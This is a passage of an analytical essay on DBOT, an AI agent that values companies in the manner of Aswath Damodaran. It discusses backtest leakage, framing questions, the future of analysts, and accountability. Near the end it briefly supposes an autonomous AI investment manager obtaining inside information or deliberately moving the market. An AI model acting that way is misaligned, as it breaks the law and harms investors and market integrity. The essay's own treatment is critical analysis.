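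The researchers also haven't published a backtest, although the possibility of one is central to their case for DBOT. A backtest might start in January 2018. DBOT would receive only the accounts, forecasts and news available by then, value every company in the S&P 500, and "buy" those it valued furthest above their market price. The researchers would compare the returns over the next few years with those of the index, then repeat the test from other starting dates.

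The main difficulty is knowledge leakage from the model's training, which an instruction to ignore later events does not remove. Even if the model has memorized no share prices, it can distort the test by assuming slightly higher margins for companies that its training text describes as successes. A small bias matters because, in the BYD valuation, one point of long-term margin changed the value by about 18%. If the model added a point for future winners and subtracted one for future losers, DBOT would appear to be good at picking stocks.

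Later information can also leak in through the data. Companies revise their past accounts. BYD's 2024 annual report, for example, marks its revenue for earlier years as restated. A database that keeps only the revised figures would give DBOT numbers that investors did not have at the time. A news search can return articles written after the test date, and a list of today's S&P 500 companies leaves out many that failed or shrank.

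No remedy is fully satisfactory. The researchers could hide company names, but the news agent needs them, and a model might identify Nvidia from its accounts alone. They could use a model trained before the test date, but no model from 2018 could do what DBOT does. They could begin the test after the model's training ended, but the record would be short for an investor who holds shares for years.

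The cleanest test is to save DBOT's valuations with their dates and compare them with later returns. Valuations of the whole S&P 500, saved when DBOT valued BYD, could now be compared with two years of returns.

Good returns would still not prove that DBOT values companies the way Damodaran does. He admits that value investors tend to sell the biggest winners too early, and Dhar and Sedoc give Nvidia and Facebook as examples from his own record. They suggest testing whether DBOT has the same bias, since a faithful copy should also sell too early and miss later gains. Leakage would especially undermine this test, because a model trained on accounts of Nvidia's rise would probably keep the shares.

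## Whether the bot replaces the expert

### Damodaran's three missing questions

Damodaran has publicly assessed one DBOT report, the BYD valuation of November 2024. Dhar and Sedoc quote his reply. It was "for the most part, well done", but it could have made its points in about half the pages. He had found that AI tends to overdo write-ups because it has access to so much data and so many earlier ones. Dhar and Sedoc thought a new instruction to the Critic agent would fix the length, so they pressed him on what the analysis lacked. He answered with three questions:

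- Will the move to electric cars go as smoothly as people predict? He expected slower adoption and a comeback for hybrids.
- Where is the Chinese government in the story? Beijing can make the difference in every major Chinese company.
- Will the market split, with BYD selling to the mass market and Tesla to wealthier buyers?

Dhar calls these framing questions, because they determine what the rest of the analysis examines. An earlier DBOT report on BYD touched on one of them, mentioning the Chinese government but not explaining how Beijing might help or obstruct the company abroad.

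Dhar and Sedoc reason that slower adoption would reduce BYD's revenue growth and that being confined to cheap cars would reduce its margins. Lower margins would reduce the valuation, since one point of long-term margin changed DBOT's estimate by about 18%. But recalculating with 5% growth instead of 7% in years two to five raises the estimate by about 3.5%. DBOT assumed that each yuan BYD invests in those years brings in 1.2 yuan of revenue. At a 7% margin, that is a return of 6% to 7% after tax, below the cost of capital of almost 9%. On DBOT's own inputs, growth reduces BYD's value, yet DBOT's text describes expansion as good news throughout. A valuer who started by asking about adoption would have had a good chance of noticing this.

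### How one question shaped the Nvidia valuation

Dhar and Sedoc's next example is Damodaran's June 2023 valuation of Nvidia, which he began by asking whether AI was an incremental or a disruptive technology. Incremental technologies tend to create smaller markets with fairly predictable margins, while a disruptive one can create an enormous market whose size and profitability are much harder to forecast. In *AI's Winners, Losers and Wannabes*, Damodaran decides between the two by considering whether a change will last, how many kinds of business it affects and whether it alters how people live and work. He had thought of AI as incremental until ChatGPT made it something everyone could relate to.

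He then asked what earlier disruptions had done for investors. Personal computers, the internet, smartphones and social media had been good for the stock market as a whole, but they had produced a few big winners and many losers. Nvidia looked like a winner, because it already had about 80% of a $15 billion market for AI chips. He chose these inputs:

| Value driver | Damodaran's figure | Basis |
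|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $267 billion in 2033 | Nvidia still dominates AI chips, with a smaller share of a far larger market, and wins 15% of the market for car chips |
| Operating margin | 40%, counting research as investment | Nvidia earned 42.5% in 2020 and 38.4% in 2021 |
| Sales-to-capital ratio | 1.15, up from 0.65 in 2022 | The median for the industry worldwide |
| Cost of capital | 12.21%, falling towards 8.85% | The average for American chipmakers, then for the whole market |

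The answer to the opening question affects revenue most. Forecasts for the AI chip market in 2030 ranged from $200 billion to almost $300 billion. If the market reaches $250 billion and Nvidia keeps 60% of it, Nvidia's sales would be $150 billion. If AI had turned out to be incremental and the market had only tripled to $45 billion, the same share would give $27 billion in sales. At a 40% margin, the difference in profit is about $49 billion a year before tax, although Nvidia would also have to invest about $107 billion more to reach the higher figure. To allow for the uncertainty, Damodaran ran a simulation in which the margin varied between 30% and 50%.

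His valuation was still well below the share price. He concluded that Nvidia would need another market or two with as much potential as AI to justify the price, and he sold half his shares. The framing question drew his attention to the right market, but it didn't keep him from selling too early. Dhar and Sedoc offer no evidence that valuations that begin with such questions are more accurate than others.

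### Why the questions are hard to ask

Dhar explains the difficulty with an idea from Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and AI pioneer. In 1973 Simon described "ill-structured problems", which have no clear definition until somebody asks a good question or makes an assumption that narrows them. Completing the Ginzu spreadsheet is fairly well structured, because the user knows which cells to fill in. But the user first has to decide whether BYD is mainly a carmaker or an instrument of Chinese industrial policy, and the spreadsheet has no cell for that decision.

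Dhar also draws on the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who studies "superforecasters", people whose predictions are unusually accurate. They tend to start with an outside view. To estimate the chance of a recession next year, for example, they first ask how often recessions have happened in the past hundred years and then adjust that base rate for current conditions, while most people turn to the latest employment figures. Dhar told The Motley Fool that Damodaran is a superforecaster too, and pointed out that Damodaran looked at margins across the semiconductor industry before settling on Nvidia's. Dhar bases this on how Damodaran reasons, whereas Tetlock identified his superforecasters by scoring their predictions in a tournament.

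Base rates account for only part of what Damodaran does. DBOT's comparables agent can already look up a typical chipmaker's margin, but deciding what to compare a company with is harder. In 2023 Nvidia was both a chipmaker and a supplier of a disruptive technology, and the two comparisons suggest very different growth rates. Sometimes the base rate helps little even when the comparison is obvious. Dhar and Sedoc note that the government is almost always involved in large Chinese companies, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't provide a figure for growth or margin.

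Damodaran's students also have trouble with framing questions. He told Dhar and Sedoc that his students fail to step back and look at the whole company. DBOT therefore lacked a skill that most people lack too. Dhar and Sedoc attribute this skill to tacit knowledge, which a person has but can't fully put into words. Damodaran built his up over decades of valuing companies and keeping track of his mistakes. Dhar and Sedoc leave open whether a model could learn it from his writings.

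### Damodaran's attempt to stay ahead

Damodaran responded publicly to the bot in August 2024, on his blog and in the *Financial Times*. On the blog, he argued that AI most threatens work that is mechanical and follows fixed rules. The appraisals that accountants and courts use mostly follow rules, and he expected AI to produce them for free and follow the rules more closely. Valuing a company for investment, however, depends on principles, which take judgment to apply.

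Bias is another weakness. A business owner facing a divorce wants a low valuation, and the appraiser knows it. In later slides, Damodaran argues that people whose bias makes them predictable are easy for a machine to copy. By that reasoning, his own habit of selling winners too early should be relatively easy to automate.

Damodaran proposed to defend himself against the bot by remaining a generalist, like Filippo Brunelleschi, the artist who taught himself enough engineering to build the dome of Florence's cathedral. He would keep connecting stories to numbers, although he considers storytelling his weak side. He would try to work out answers before looking them up, because he lost his ability to read maps once he relied on GPS. He would also leave himself idle time, because two of his favourite posts came to him while he was shovelling snow and walking his dog.

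Being a generalist is probably the weakest of these defences. Damodaran imagined a bot trained to specialise in one topic, but the language models inside DBOT learned from text on almost every topic. Exercising his reasoning and letting his mind wander may keep him sharp, but neither is evidence that a machine cannot do his work. Storytelling was a better defence in 2024, when DBOT's reports were wordy and missed the larger questions.

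By early 2026 Damodaran was less sure of it. In *The AI Disruption* (Damodaran, 2026), he writes that the bot can replicate much of what he does "almost effortlessly", despite quirks and occasional problems. It has become much better at telling stories, and he admits, "I need to up my game." He thinks it may soon be able to write his posts and teach his classes.

Damodaran has watched DBOT develop for two years and knows his own method better than anyone, so his opinion carries some weight. But he gave no examples or scores. In the same year, DBOT valued SpaceX at half his figure, so a bot may well write like him without reaching his conclusions.

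He advises everyone to act as if a bot were learning their job, because preparing for one will make them better at their work even if it never arrives. He compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the better bet even for a doubter.

Press coverage focused on Damodaran's career advice. Benzinga's *Dean Of Valuation Aswath Damodaran Shares 3 Ways To Beat The Bot* didn't mention Dhar's bot and listed secrecy as the first of three steps. It included his warning that secrecy may not be feasible, but not that he, as a teacher, doesn't want it for himself. He thinks AI could work out many people's methods from their actions anyway. Sooran's *Video Killed the Radio Star* summarizes the *Financial Times* article more fully, but its subtitle says AI will make specialists unnecessary, while Damodaran had claimed only that generalists would gain. Gradient Flow correctly identified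 DBOT's main weakness as framing questions, but it also called such abilities "distinctively human", and version 1.0 of one bot isn't enough evidence for that.

### What Dhar expects for analysts

Dhar's own view has changed a lot. In 2015 he thought that machines could take over shorter-term investing, but that only people could judge a company's quality over the long term. He still held that view in 2017, according to an excerpt in NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar discusses the future of work in investment management*.

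By April 2025, Dhar and Sedoc expected bots like theirs to replace junior analysts "(or train them)" and make experienced analysts more productive, provided the bots' reports were accurate and at least as good as human ones. They expected an expert to supply the framing questions for the foreseeable future, and DBOT to get better at asking them in the longer run.

If learning to frame a valuation takes decades of practice, firms that replace junior analysts with the bot will eventually run short of experts. Using it to train junior analysts instead might avoid this. In an early 2026 essay for *Psychology Today*, reproduced on QOSHE as *Are You Obsolete?*, Dhar imagines an AI that interviews a student for an analyst's job as Damodaran would, but he does not report having tried it.

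Higher productivity need not mean fewer analysts either. In *THE AI RECKONING*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The MOST Important Thing, the market researcher Jim Bianco says that hundreds of thousands of accounting clerks lost their jobs after the electronic spreadsheet was invented in 1979. Companies then hired an even larger number of financial analysts, he says, because figures in electronic form were worth analysing. A similar outcome is conceivable for DBOT, given Dhar's interest in scenarios. His May 2026 essay gives the example of testing how different tariff and regulatory regimes would affect technology companies, which would take an analyst months or years without the bot.

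He described a small version of this on the podcast. He asked DBOT to value Apple on the assumption that the company needed an innovative product, perhaps in virtual reality, and DBOT focused on product lines and their revenue. He then told it to assume a long trade war with China. DBOT estimated Apple's business from China at about $150 billion, calculated that 60% tariffs would take $90 billion of it, and turned to how far margins would shrink and who would absorb the loss. The $90 billion is only a starting point, since Apple could raise prices or move production. Dhar had supplied only the scenario, and DBOT itself identified the margin as the value driver to examine.

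In the *Psychology Today* essay, Dhar no longer expects asking questions to remain a job for people. His latest trading strategy took a couple of years to develop, and he estimates that a handful of talented data scientists could now do the work in days if they knew what to ask. He says it is "just a matter of time" before AI learns to ask the right questions itself and to recognise when a result feels wrong.

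His later comment to Sincere is harder to interpret. When asked whether he would become obsolete, he said the short answer was yes, "but only as long as they can ask the right questions" and interpret the intermediate results. "They" may mean the machines or the people using them, and the dispute is about which of the two must do this work.

### Whether framing will stay a human job

The argument that DBOT will assist experts and not replace them relies heavily on the lack of good opening questions in its reports from 2024, which it wrote with models of the GPT-4o generation. This weakness may have come as much from DBOT's design as from the models. No agent in the published algorithm had the task of asking an opening question, so the lack of good ones is poor evidence that the models couldn't produce them. Dhar and Sedoc state that DBOT can't generate comparable questions on its own, but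 they describe no experiment in which they asked it to.

Such an experiment would be cheap. Damodaran, his students and several current models could each write three questions about the same twenty companies, and experienced investors could rank the questions without knowing who wrote them. The researchers would have to avoid companies that Damodaran has already written about, because a model might reproduce his questions from its training data. If the models did badly, the result would justify keeping an expert in charge of framing, but only until better models came along.

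DBOT's factual mistakes are a stronger reason to keep people involved for now, but an expert who supplies the questions and reads the finished report can easily miss a wrong number. In the BYD report, DBOT counted only 38% of the company's shares. Its designers found no errors, and the comments they quote from Damodaran concern length and framing. He was judging a write-up and may not have checked the figures. A person or a separate program would also have to check each input against its source.

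### Trust, herding and accountability

Dhar would not let an AI choose his investments unless he had tested its outputs. He told Sincere that he would want to know how credible its answers are and how much they change when the investment thesis changes. Nobody has published such a test of DBOT.

Dhar and Sedoc hope to "democratize" long-term investing by giving ordinary investors an expert's method, and they believe DBOT's written reports make the basis for its decisions transparent. But they also warn that even the creators of such agents do not fully understand how the agents reason. A report shows which growth rate DBOT used, but the explanation it gives may not be the actual reason DBOT chose that rate.

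Investors may also trust a report because it sounds like Damodaran. Scammers have already used AI to make a fake video of him for a scheme that promised returns of 60% or more. Damodaran says that competent scammers would have had their bot take his class, construct a plausible story about a company and put it into his spreadsheet, which is close to what DBOT does.

If many people came to trust the same bot, its mistakes would affect the whole market. Dhar told Sincere that this kind of herding could cause bigger shocks, and that AI "starts to become the market itself", though he thinks investors are nowhere near that point. In principle, value investors steady prices by buying shares that have fallen below their estimates. Thousands of people using DBOT might do so less reliably because they would all rely on the same errors, such as a wrong share count. DBOT also revises its inputs based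 on the market price, so a falling price could lower its estimate too. Dhar and Sedoc worry that problems could develop faster if people connect DBOT to automated agents that trade on earnings reports or major news.

They also ask who is accountable when an AI investment manager loses a lot of money, obtains inside information without anyone realising or deliberately moves the market. They suggest that regulators may need a new class of autonomous AI investment entities, with rules like those for people and companies. This seems premature for DBOT as published, because it writes reports and somebody else decides whether to trade. A separate legal status could leave investors worse off if it let a firm blame its software, which has no money to compensate them.

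Damodaran's rule for his spreadsheet is that whoever chose the inputs is responsible for the value. In DBOT a language model chooses them, so the responsibility would have to pass to the firm that offers the bot or the investor who relies on it. Damodaran expects some jobs that AI could already do to survive because someone has to be accountable for the decisions. In his 2026 essay, he gives the example of the "fairness opinions" that banks write about the price of a takeover, which he considers useless except as protection against lawsuits. He guesses that the Delaware courts, which hear many of these cases, are not ready for a bot to testify in defense of a deal, even if its work is better than a banker's.
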